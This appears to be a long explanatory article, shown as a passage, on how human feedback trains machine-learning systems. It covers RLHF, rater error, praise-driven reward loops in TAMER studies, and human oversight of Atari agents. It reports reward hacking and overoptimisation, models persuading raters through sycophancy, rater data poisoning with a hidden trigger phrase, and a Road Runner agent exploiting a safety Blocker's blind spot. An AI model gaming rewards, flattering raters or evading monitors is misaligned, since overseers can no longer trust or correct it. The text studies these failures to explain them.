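# Harmful and misleading human feedback in machine learning, and why human feedback is hard to scale

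## How machines learn from people, and how the input can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In the classic version, a programmer writes the scoring rule beforehand, which works well for a video game with points. For many jobs, nobody can write such a rule. There is no formula for a helpful answer or a well-kept kitchen, though most people can recognise one. So researchers have people reward, correct, compare or rate what the system does, and the system learns from that feedback.

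Learning from human feedback can fail because the feedback is wrong, and the system then learns the wrong thing, often thoroughly. It can also stall because good feedback is scarce. People are slow and expensive compared with a machine that produces thousands of outputs in the time a person takes to read one.

### A thermostat that learns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of learning agents with a thermostat that has to learn its own rule, unlike a household thermostat, which follows a fixed one. At every step, it reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds it settles on a sensible rule, such as "on below 70, off otherwise".

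That rule is the policy: the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its next action or answer. The reward is the number that the system tries to make as large as possible over time. "Over time" needs a definition too, because a point now and a point next week need not count the same. The quantity to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point today; with γ = 0.5 it is worth about a thousandth. In chat assistants, Lambert notes, developers usually set γ to 1, because they treat the whole reply as a single action with a single reward at the end.

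Now remove the temperature-based score and let the person in the room supply it. Everything else in this subject follows from that substitution.

### What people can contribute

Demonstration requires the most from the person, who performs the task while the system records each situation and the action the person chose. The system then learns to copy those actions. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe two drawbacks in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. No person can demonstrate some tasks, such as moving a simulated body that has many joints and looks nothing like a human one. A system that only copies also tends to drift into situations the demonstrator never entered, where its errors compound.

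Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, define advice as any teaching signal that a person can give without carrying out the task. It may come before training starts, as if-then rules or constraints, or during the task, as a suggestion about the next move. The person needs to know what the system should do and to put it in a form the system can use. The definition also covers signals of approval or disapproval of what the system has just done, for which a button press is usually enough, but much of the literature treats these as a separate category called evaluative feedback.

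Giving evaluative feedback requires judgement rather than skill at the task. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach who could never match the athlete but can tell a good performance from a bad one. They cite a 2018 experiment by Warnell and colleagues in which agents trained to play an Atari bowling game became better at it than their trainers. The trainer does, however, have to stay attentive throughout the session and give feedback at the right moments.

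Intervention requires even closer attention, because a person must watch the agent and block a dangerous action before it takes effect. A lapse of one second may be enough to let such an action through.

A preference comparison is a person's choice of the better of two outputs or two clips of behaviour. Each comparison takes little effort but gives the system little information. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, regard comparisons as a small part of what people can express. One of their running examples is a household robot that must learn where its new owners keep things. An owner could show it the right shelf once, but with comparisons alone, the owner can only keep picking the less bad of two attempts.

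### The three steps of RLHF

Comparisons nonetheless became the standard human input for training language models, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a model that can already answer questions, though not very well.

First, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater (any person, paid or unpaid, who judges a system's outputs) picks the best one. Second, engineers train another model, the reward model, to predict those choices, so that it can supply the reward in the person's place. Third, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT inherited, Lambert gives figures of 33,000 prompts for the reward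 model and 31,000 for the final step. Developers often repeat the process several times.

The second step needs a way to turn choices into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = R(A) − R(B)

If A has a reward of 3.2 and B has a reward of 1.0, the difference d is 2.2, e^(−2.2) is about 0.11, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1/1.11, or about 90%. If the rewards are equal, it is 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

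The formula does not account for accidental clicks. Suppose A is far better than B and every rater knows it, but raters click the wrong side one time in ten. The best-fitting difference between the scores of A and B is then 2.2, no matter how much better A is, so the reward model learns a mild preference where the raters had a strong one.

Pairwise comparisons also lose strength of feeling when the rater's judgement varies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Option A always looks worth 1 to the rater. Option B looks worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the rater overlooks its merit and values it at 0. B's average value is 4, yet the rater prefers A in six comparisons out of ten. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's,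 so a policy that only maximises this reward will always choose A.

After the second step, the reward model's predictions of human approval replace human judgments in training the policy. With enough training, the policy learns to exploit errors in those predictions. Its score then rises while the real quality of its outputs falls, which is called reward overoptimisation. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty for straying from the original model, language models often ended up producing nonsense that scored well.

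### Five routes to wrong input

Sometimes the person does nothing wrong and the algorithm misinterprets the signal. An occupant who presses "good" while the room warms from 60°F to 65°F means "keep going", but an algorithm that treats the press as a reward for being at 65°F will keep the room there. Zhang and colleagues sort existing algorithms by how they interpret a press: as a reward for this instant, a rating that already includes future consequences, or a measure of how far the action beats the agent's usual behaviour. The third interpretation reflects trainers' tendency to stop praising what the agent already does reliably. MacGlashan and colleagues showed in 2017, with artificial feedback, that these algorithms converge only if the assumed meaning fits the actual one. Silence must also be interpreted correctly. In 2015, Cederborg and colleagues told trainers that silence would count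 as approval, or as disapproval, and the agent did well only when it interpreted silence the same way. A bad mismatch can create a positive cycle, a loop of behaviour that returns to its starting point with more reward than punishment, so the agent gains reward each time it repeats the loop.

Raters also make honest mistakes because they get tired, hurried and bored, and many earn a fixed sum per item, which rewards haste. One common way to gauge these mistakes is inter-rater agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Casper and colleagues collect figures of 63% to 77% from three language-model projects, though some of these compare raters with researchers rather than with other raters. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than error. Adding raters averages out random mistakes but does not correct a misconception that most of them share.

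Even a careful rater can make mistakes under partial observation, which means seeing too little of what happened to judge it correctly. In the best-known case, a simulated hand appeared to grasp a ball because it had moved between the ball and the camera. A more sophisticated reward model can't fix this kind of error, because the rater never saw the fact needed to make the judgement.

In persuasion, unlike an honest mistake, the output itself causes the rater's error, for instance by sounding confident while being wrong, or through sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. The main measure to watch is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. Persuasion can grow during training because the model learns to produce more answers like the wrong ones that raters approve, while ordinary carelessness stays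 roughly constant.

Last, the rater may lie. Data poisoning means supplying false training data on purpose to change what a system learns. A malicious rater might judge fairly except when a certain phrase appears, then always prefer the harmful answer, so that the phrase becomes a hidden trigger for harmful answers.

These categories overlap in practice. A rushed rater who approves a confident wrong answer has been both careless and persuaded, and it may be impossible to tell how much each contributed. The categories are still worth separating because they need different fixes. For example, paying raters by the hour won't correct a misread signal, and a better camera angle won't stop a rater from lying.

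### Time per judgement, times number of judgements

The bill in human hours is one line of arithmetic:

total human time = time per judgement × number of judgements

*Look Before You Leap* (2021) applies this formula to one of the easiest kinds of labeling. A person marked the moments when a simulated agent ran into an obstacle, taking roughly a tenth of a second per label. The human's part of the two simpler tasks took about three hours, which is enough time for about 108,000 labels at that pace.

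Comparing two long answers to a medical question is slow. If each comparison took five minutes, 33,000 of them, one for each InstructGPT reward-model prompt, would take 2,750 hours, or well over a year of full-time work for one person. Getting three opinions on each comparison to catch mistakes would raise the total to 8,250 hours.

The obvious ways to save on human feedback all create other problems. For example, people judge less accurately when they have less time. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) reports a maze experiment in which people marked each move of an agent as right or wrong. As the gap between moves shrank from 1.5 seconds to 1.0 and then to 0.5, they became less accurate on both right and wrong moves. The researchers had some interest in this result because they wanted to motivate a method that reads brain signals instead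 of button presses, but a drop in accuracy is hardly surprising.

With fewer human judgements, the reward model has to extrapolate to more cases that nobody has judged. Active querying reduces this problem by sending people the items whose answers are expected to be most informative. It relies on the model's estimates of its own confidence, which Casper and colleagues warn can be unreliable. Hiring more people at once produces the judgements sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total hours of work and adds people to train and check. Better raters cost more and may not be available immediately. Lambert says that buyers of mathematics or coding data must book raters weeks ahead. AI feedback, which uses a model's judgements in training in place of human ones, avoids these limits on human labour altogether, but *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025)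 cautions that it can carry over, or even amplify, the supervising model's biases.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system well with limited human time and ability. The definition includes ability because more time does not always help. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

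### The 2023 survey as a map

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF in their survey: ten in collecting human feedback, five in the reward model, six in the policy, and two that come from training the reward model and policy together. They classify 13 as tractable, meaning that better practice could reasonably address them within RLHF. They classify the other ten as fundamental. Better practice may make these milder, but overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF, so developers must either avoid RLHF or add other safeguards.

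The five ways input can be wrong fall on both sides. The first row is only a loose match, because the survey's entry covers more than a misread button press.

| Route | Closest problem in the survey | Label | Reason that Casper and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm misreads | A reward function captures a person's values poorly | Fundamental | Better modelling helps, but perfect modelling of context is out of reach |
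| Honest mistake | Raters slip through lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks |
| Honest mistake on a hard task | Raters cannot judge difficult work well | Fundamental | Human cognitive capacity has limits |
| Rater sees too little | Partial observation | Tractable | Developers can show raters everything the policy observes |
| Rater is persuaded | Models can mislead raters | Fundamental | People stay fallible, above all when training pushes against them |
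| Rater lies | Individual raters can poison data | Tractable | Better selection of raters and quality checks |

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classifies the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental because better methods can improve it but not eliminate it. Diverse examples and long conversations take more effort to judge, and budgets are finite. The paper classifies individual bad raters as a tractable problem because a developer using RLHF can screen, check and replace them.

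Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and several of their labels marginal. A tractable problem can still be unsolved and expensive to fix. They say that nobody yet knew how feasible it was for raters to poison the data, and a rater who cheats only when a rare phrase appears would pass most spot checks. Screening and double-checking also take money from a budget already strained by the fundamental problem, the tradeoff between cost and quality. Any method that relies on human judgement faces that tradeoff, so it reflects the limits of people at least as much as those of RLHF.

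The survey is also from 2023, and some later evidence supports its pessimistic classifications. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of RLHF, cites a 2024 proof that a single reward model cannot represent a population with diverse preferences, a problem the survey had classified as fundamental. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) adds that comparisons teach reasoning badly because robust habits, such as checking one's work, do well across many questions but often lose when answers are compared one question at a time.

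Training practice has also changed. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer training process, in which a program rather than a human rater scores answers to mathematics and coding problems wherever it can verify them. This relieves raters of some of their work but leaves them with the questions that no program can check, where it is also hardest to detect that a rater is mistaken or has been misled.

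## Trainers' praise that makes agents avoid the goal

A trainer can judge nearly every step correctly and still end up with an agent that never finishes the task. Ordinary encouragement is enough to cause this, because people praise more than they scold. An algorithm that maximizes total praise will learn to repeat whatever keeps bringing it, instead of finishing the task.

Researchers worked this out on very small tasks: a toy car between two hills, a robot in a maze of 30 squares, and a cartoon dog beside a garden. The maze is small enough that one can search for every loop and add up its rewards, which is impractical for most systems that people use.

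### Two keys and no future

In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method in which a person teaches an agent with two keys on a keyboard. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to send +1 when something looks good and the other to send −1 when something looks bad. The trainer can press a key several times for emphasis.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe how TAMER uses each press. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER divides credit for the press among the steps the agent took a moment earlier. From these labelled steps, it builds a model that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for any action in any situation. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores later rewards, which means its discount factor is 0.

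Discount factors below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward. But when Knox and Stone looked up what earlier projects with human trainers had used, in some cases by writing to the researchers, they found values such as 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One project had used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of an immediate one. Nobody had remarked that all these agents were short-sighted.

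### Why going in circles pays

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone's explanation starts from trainers' tendency to give more praise than punishment. They reviewed the records of 46 people who had taught TAMER agents, 27 of them to play Tetris and 19 to drive the toy car. Of the 46, 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. The agents' success doesn't explain this, because eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game also gave more praise than punishment. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people praised more often than they punished during the first quarter of training, when the agents were generally at their worst.

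In a maze task that ends when the agent reaches the exit, such a trainer praises steps that look promising. This praise very likely creates a positive cycle somewhere in the maze (Knox and Stone call it a positive circuit), which the agent can repeat indefinitely. Reaching the exit gives the agent one last reward and ends the attempt, while repeating the cycle gives it more reward each time.

With a discount factor of 1, the income adds up to infinity, and no payment at the exit can match it, however large. A discount factor slightly below 1 makes the total finite but not small. Suppose the loop pays 0.5 per step on average and the discount factor is 0.99. Then circling is worth

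0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.5 / 0.01 = 50

(The 2012 paper misprints this sum as 100, although the sentence around it has the right figure of about 50.) One press of the key is worth 1, so the trainer would have to hammer it more than fifty times at the exit to make finishing the better deal. The same loop is worth much less to an agent that discounts more heavily:

| Discount factor | Value of circling for ever at 0.5 per step |
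|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 1 | no limit |

At a discount factor of 0, a single press at the exit outweighs the reward from the loop. At 0.7 it takes two presses, which is still easy, and at 0.9 it takes more than five.

Praise can lead an agent to avoid the goal when the agent gives heavy weight to distant rewards and its task has many separately rewarded steps and a definite end. A discount factor of 1 doesn't cause this problem for most chat assistants, because a reply that gets a single score contains no loop of rewarded steps.

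### The toy car and the maze

In the mountain car task, the car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the agent has to rock back and forth between two slopes to build up speed. Knox and Stone froze models of 19 trainers' rewards, built from old TAMER sessions, and used each model to reward new agents. These agents practised for 4,000 attempts at a range of discount factors. An attempt ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps.

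At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car using up its 400 steps in every one of the last 500 attempts. At 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at 1, and all five drove in loops. Agents often drove well at first and then got worse with practice. They were still learning to collect praise. With every one of the 19 models, the agent collected more predicted praise per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, where it drove better.

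The 19 people had been teaching a short-sighted agent, and they might have pressed the keys differently for an agent that looked ahead. So Knox and Stone ran another experiment in which trainers taught the same agent that was being tested. They recruited people online to teach a robot to cross a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves, and randomly assigned each person to one of five discount factors. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained.

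The results again got worse as the discount factor rose. More agents reached the exit all five times with a discount factor of 0 than with 1, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could well have been chance. With only seven to ten people per group, the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. After training, the researchers searched each of the 42 trainers' reward models for loops and found at least one with positive total reward in 35 of them.

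The trainers did try to adapt. All ten people who taught the most short-sighted agents gave mostly praise, but most of those who taught agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 1 gave mostly punishment. One man in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Even so, half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment left a positive cycle in the maze. To remove every such cycle, a trainer has to make sure that no route from a square back to itself gives a positive total reward.

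### What people mean by "good dog"

The trainers may have meant their praise as a comment on the agent's behavior rather than as an incentive. Ho, Littman and colleagues describe both readings of praise in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). When a parent gives a small child a sticker for using the toilet, the sticker could be an incentive, since the child likes stickers and will act to get more of them. It could also be a comment that tells the child this was the right thing to do.

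The two readings recommend the same behaviour for a single action, but they differ when a learner can go back and repeat the praised action. Suppose a trainer praises a dog for walking along a path towards the house and scolds it for stepping into the garden. If the scolding is a comment on the action, the dog should stay out of the garden. If it is a penalty to weigh against praise, cutting through the garden may be worth it, because the dog can return to the start of the path and collect all the praise again.

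Ho and colleagues turned this into an experiment with 39 people recruited online. Each person watched a cartoon dog make 24 single moves on a small grid and responded to each move on a continuous scale. The scale ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, no response and praise to treats, and the researchers coded it from −1 to +1. They told people that every move came from a different dog, and that the aim was for each dog to reach the house by itself while staying on the path.

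They then added up the responses along one loop of six steps: up, up, right, down, down, left. The loop takes the dog along part of the path, then back through the garden to its starting square. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

Ho and colleagues found that 92% of participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to getting nothing at all. Participants therefore don't seem to have assumed that dogs live in the moment, which would have made the loop harmless. They gave feedback that offered this trade even though they expected a dog to take it, which is hard to explain if they thought of praise as a reward the dog would try to accumulate.

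The idea that people use feedback to comment on actions doesn't fit every participant. When the researchers grouped participants by their patterns of response, 17 did roughly what it predicts, rewarding correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. Another 17 praised the dog for being in an acceptable place, even when it was walking along the path away from the house. This creates a worse loop, because the dog can collect praise just by pacing up and down the path. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

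In a further experiment, 37 people taught a single dog over eight game days. The dog appeared to improve, made no mistakes on days six and seven, and started round the loop on day eight. The average net reward for the loop fell to +0.67, but 24 of the 37 people still gave it a positive net reward. Praise for correct steps had shrunk over the days without reaching zero, as if some trainers were gradually phasing it out.

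However, the dog's moves were scripted, so participants could not change them and never saw a dog learn to exploit their praise. People do change their habits when an agent ignores encouragement, as the trainers in Knox and Stone's maze did. The dog experiments therefore show only how people teach before anything has gone wrong. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, also concluded from three sets of experiments that people have a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments to communicate.

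### Ignoring the future

On this view, TAMER's short-sightedness was a sensible choice. An agent with a discount factor of 0 ignores future praise, so the two readings lead to the same behavior, and the agent does whatever the trainer would approve of most at that moment. Such an agent is also easier to build, because predicting the next reward is an ordinary prediction problem with well-developed tools.

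The trainer has to micromanage a short-sighted agent, because it learns what to do on each square without learning where it is supposed to end up. If someone blocks its usual route, its model doesn't help it find another, and the trainer has to teach the detour step by step. It would also do badly with the 17 people who praised the dog for being anywhere on the path. If walking towards the house and away from it earn the same approval, an agent that looks only at the next reward has no basis for choosing between them.

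A designer could keep the long horizon and make every reward negative, so that the agent loses points by delaying. This works in a maze where every ending is a success, but Knox and Stone reject it as a general remedy because some tasks can also end in failure. A driving agent that loses a point every second could stop its losses fastest by crashing. The designer would have to know beforehand that every ending was good, and the trainer could no longer tell the agent which endings were good.

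### Making the task unending

Their own remedy is to return the agent to the start when it reaches the exit and keep counting its rewards. Finishing then no longer cuts off future rewards, and general encouragement loses its effect. If praise adds 0.5 to the reward at every step, then at a discount factor of 0.99 every way of behaving earns the same extra 50, so only the differences in reward between steps matter.

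The algorithm they built for this, VI-TAMER, learns the trainer's rewards just as TAMER does and also keeps recalculating how much future reward each square of the maze leads to. It updates its estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times per move, so its plan follows the trainer's latest presses almost at once. But it needs to know beforehand where each move leads.

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with the unending version and 107 trainers after exclusions. Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose, except at 1, which is usually unsuitable for a task without an end. The group at 0.99 had the largest share of agents that reached the exit all five times, though not by a reliable margin. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent with live human reward.

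Training with a discount factor of 0.99 also taught agents something about the goal itself, a benefit that TAMER gives up. Knox and Stone placed the 19 agents successfully trained at 0.99 on ten squares off the best route, and 18 of them found the exit from all ten. When the best route was blocked just before the exit, only 9 of the 19 found a way round, though none of the agents with discount factors below 0.9 did. Agents with different discount factors may also have visited different squares during training, which makes the comparison less clear.

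VI-TAMER's advantage depends on updating every square, but a real task may have far too many situations to update them all. Practical algorithms therefore tend to concentrate on situations near the agent's current one. When Knox and Stone tried such an algorithm in the unending maze, the median agent took 250 steps to reach the exit for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that praise again caused the delay. Every square starts with a value of zero, and the algorithm most often updates the squares near the agent, so those squares accumulate praise. The agent then returns to them because they look valuable. The trainer can't praise the squares near the exit because the agent doesn't go there.

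The toy car showed a similar limit. Making its task unending improved performance at every discount factor of 0.3 or higher, but the car still drove very badly at discount factors above 0.9.

Knox and Stone also tested the maze with a pit placed closer to the start than the exit was. VI-TAMER still did best when the task was unending. But in the version that ended, the weaker planner reached the exit ten times more often than VI-TAMER did. Knox and Stone guessed that the weaker planner was less likely to find the loops that earned high reward. Weaker planning can help when the agent has the wrong objective. For applications at the time, they recommended the short-sighted approach and left far-sighted learning to research.

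### Praise relative to what the agent usually does

TAMER and VI-TAMER both assume that the same action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with another virtual dog. Participants learned that their dog was already bad, alright or good at walking to a goal without crossing certain squares, and watched it behave accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route.

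People rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to +50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They were rating the step against what they had come to expect from the dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this with a quantity called the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the agent currently does

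Suppose a dog can take three routes worth 1, 5 and 10, and its trainer responds to each route's advantage, which is how much better the route is than what the dog usually does. If the dog nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about +4, and the trainer praises the dog for taking it. If the dog nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −5, and the trainer scolds the dog for taking it. Once the dog always takes the best route, that route's advantage is zero, so the trainer stops praising the dog for it. An agent that treats praise as reward to maximise would then stop receiving reward for the best route and might start trying others.

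The advantage model fits people's feedback imperfectly, and it predicts the direction of the feedback more reliably than its size. A dog whose performance was alright and stays alright has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3, which looks more like impatience. The dog owners in the 2015 experiments also kept praising steps their dog had already mastered.

In COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, praise makes the action just taken more likely in that situation, a scolding makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. COACH never adds up future praise, so it doesn't choose a loop of actions in order to collect more praise. The trainer looks ahead instead, judging whether each action is better than what the agent usually does.

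The researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that used its camera image to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including following a ball and moving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

TAMER's main weakness was forgetting, and one demonstration showed why. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball with a burst of rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove off. TAMER had recorded a large expected reward for staying, and the single reward was much smaller, so it lowered that estimate below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes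 the robot more likely to stay.

This is a persuasive demonstration of what can go wrong with TAMER, but weak evidence of how COACH would do with ordinary users, because the trainer was a co-author who knew how the algorithm would treat each press. Even if feedback follows the advantage, COACH is only guaranteed to reach a policy that no small change would improve, and a very different policy might be much better. The trainer also has to guess the agent's habits by watching it. COACH doesn't correct for people who praise a dog for walking the wrong way along the right path, so their praise would make that step more likely.

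### Ratings that drift

If people judge an agent against its recent behaviour, their standards should rise as it improves. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for this shift in ratings from 50 people who had each guided agents in three visual games, for five or ten minutes per game. They found cases where the same person had given very different ratings to nearly identical stretches of play at least 100 time steps apart. Changing standards would produce this pattern, but so would lapses in attention, and the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

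Pref-GUIDE addresses this by comparing ratings only with others from the same few seconds. It takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs. In each pair, the stretch of behavior with the higher rating counts as preferred, but if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from these pairs as it would from comparisons people made directly.

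A shift in a trainer's standards cancels out when one rating is subtracted from another. Someone who rates two moves 0.6 and 0.2 early in the session might expect more later and rate them 0.1 and −0.3, but the gap is 0.4 both times. Subtraction also removes the zero point, which determines whether an agent in a task that can end gets more reward by delaying the end. A designer who switches from praise to comparisons still has to choose a zero point.

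Ji and Chen used these reward models to continue training after the people had left. For the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, each person's own model beat the earlier method, which predicted the raw ratings, in all three games. With all 50 people, the individual models did slightly worse than the earlier method in one game. Having all the models vote on each pair fixed this, and the voting version also beat expert-designed rewards in the two games that had them. So the five-second windows deal with slow drift, but the protection against a careless individual came from having dozens of people.

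### Advice in place of praise

Loops can also appear without praise. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) used a version without enemies and gave an agent a harmless-looking rule to go up when on a ladder. They did this by raising the agent's estimate of the value of going up. The agent got stuck climbing down the ladder so that it could climb up again.

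No trainer was pressing a key here, but as in the maze, an agent can collect a bonus for progress repeatedly if there is no matching penalty for going back. The problem looks milder in the paper's scores than in the story. Golivand and colleagues had GPT-5 write three rules for playing well, then checked agents against them. Agents with the ladder advice alone satisfied all three, as did agents with no advice. Only agents that got the advice together with extra hand-designed rewards fell short, satisfying two.

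The same researchers got much better results by letting the agent ask for advice when it was most unsure what to do. In a harder version of Kangaroo with a monkey in it, agents without advice satisfied one of the four rules. They satisfied three with at most three answers from an expert, and all four when the expert also explained which features of the situation mattered. This method still raised the value of the recommended action, so raising that value does not always create a loop, and the timing and scope of the advice also matter.

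The expert need not even be sure. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, illustrate their method with a vehicle that must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. An adviser marks squares as good or bad, on a scale from −2 to +2, and the method keeps track of how certain the adviser is. It splits each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and converts them into a probability:

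probability = belief + (prior probability × uncertainty)

With four possible moves and no other information, each move has a prior probability of 0.25. An opinion about one move with a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.3 raises that move's probability to 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.68. An adviser who has no idea gives an opinion with an uncertainty of 1, which leaves the probability at 0.25. Dagenais and David report that guidance substantially improved learning even when it was uncertain, and they argue that an uncertain hint given early can be more valuable than a confident one given late.

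In the frozen-lake example, the advice changes which moves the vehicle is likely to try, but the reward is still 1 for reaching the far side and 0 for everything else. Bad advice can still slow the vehicle down by sending it the wrong way. But circling on the ice earns no praise or other reward, so the vehicle gains nothing by staying there.

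## A person who watches every action: blocking mistakes in Atari games

Feedback on an action comes after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has driven into a pedestrian. An agent that starts with no knowledge learns to avoid a harmful action only by trying it, or something similar, and getting a bad result. To learn without any accidents, it needs someone to block harmful actions before they take effect.

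In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could spend a few hours watching an agent's every action in Atari games and blocking its mistakes, then hand the job to a program. The handover matters because such agents can need 100 million steps of practice, more than anyone can watch.

### Four and a half hours of watching

At every step, the agent proposes an action. The person either allows it or replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty for each action the person blocks. The system records all these decisions and uses them to train a classifier, which Saunders and colleagues call the Blocker. Once the Blocker's predictions match the person's decisions closely enough on examples it wasn't trained on, the Blocker takes over from the person.

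Atari games contain no real disasters, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as one. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the barriers that protect the agent. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, it was losing a life on the first level. The overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment and needed no skill at the game.

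Two of the researchers watched the agent for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then oversaw the agent for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The researchers set it to block any move it rated as even modestly likely to be disastrous, so it blocked some safe moves but was less likely to miss a disaster.

In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight caused no disasters and still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand disasters in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that the researchers had taught to head for the forbidden zone.

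Penalties worked much less well without blocking. Agents that lost points for disasters but were free to cause them never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what the penalties had taught them. A skilled agent seldom enters the forbidden zone, so it is seldom penalized, and later learning gradually overrides what it learned from earlier penalties. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Attempts ended completely only when the researchers switched off further learning and made the agent always take its top choice. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place while an agent is still learning.

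### Why Road Runner kept dying

In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate fifty-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The game's scoring rewarded the agent for losing a life at the right moment, because it could then replay part of the first level, where it earned more points than it could on the unfamiliar second level. This resembles the loops of praise in the maze, except that the points came from the game rather than from a trainer.

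An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick and kept deaths low until, after 16 million frames, the agent began running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The death rate then climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker had learned from 20,000 frames, and the deaths in them presumably didn't look like a bird at the top of the screen. The agent found this error without planning to deceive the Blocker, because random exploration over millions of frames amounts to a search for the Blocker's errors, and the game rewarded the agent for finding one.

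Mistakes in the human labels were partly to blame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames and trained the Blocker again. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The Pong Blocker still worked against an agent that sought out disasters, so an adversarial agent alone doesn't explain the failure in Road Runner. Pong's forbidden zone is one strip of the screen, which a classifier can learn from few examples. The ways to die in Road Runner are much more varied, and a person watching for a few hours did not see them all.

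### What it costs to wait for a disaster

To estimate the bill in human hours, Saunders and colleagues split the number of judgements into two factors, because a Blocker needs examples of disasters and the person has to sit through everything that happens between them:

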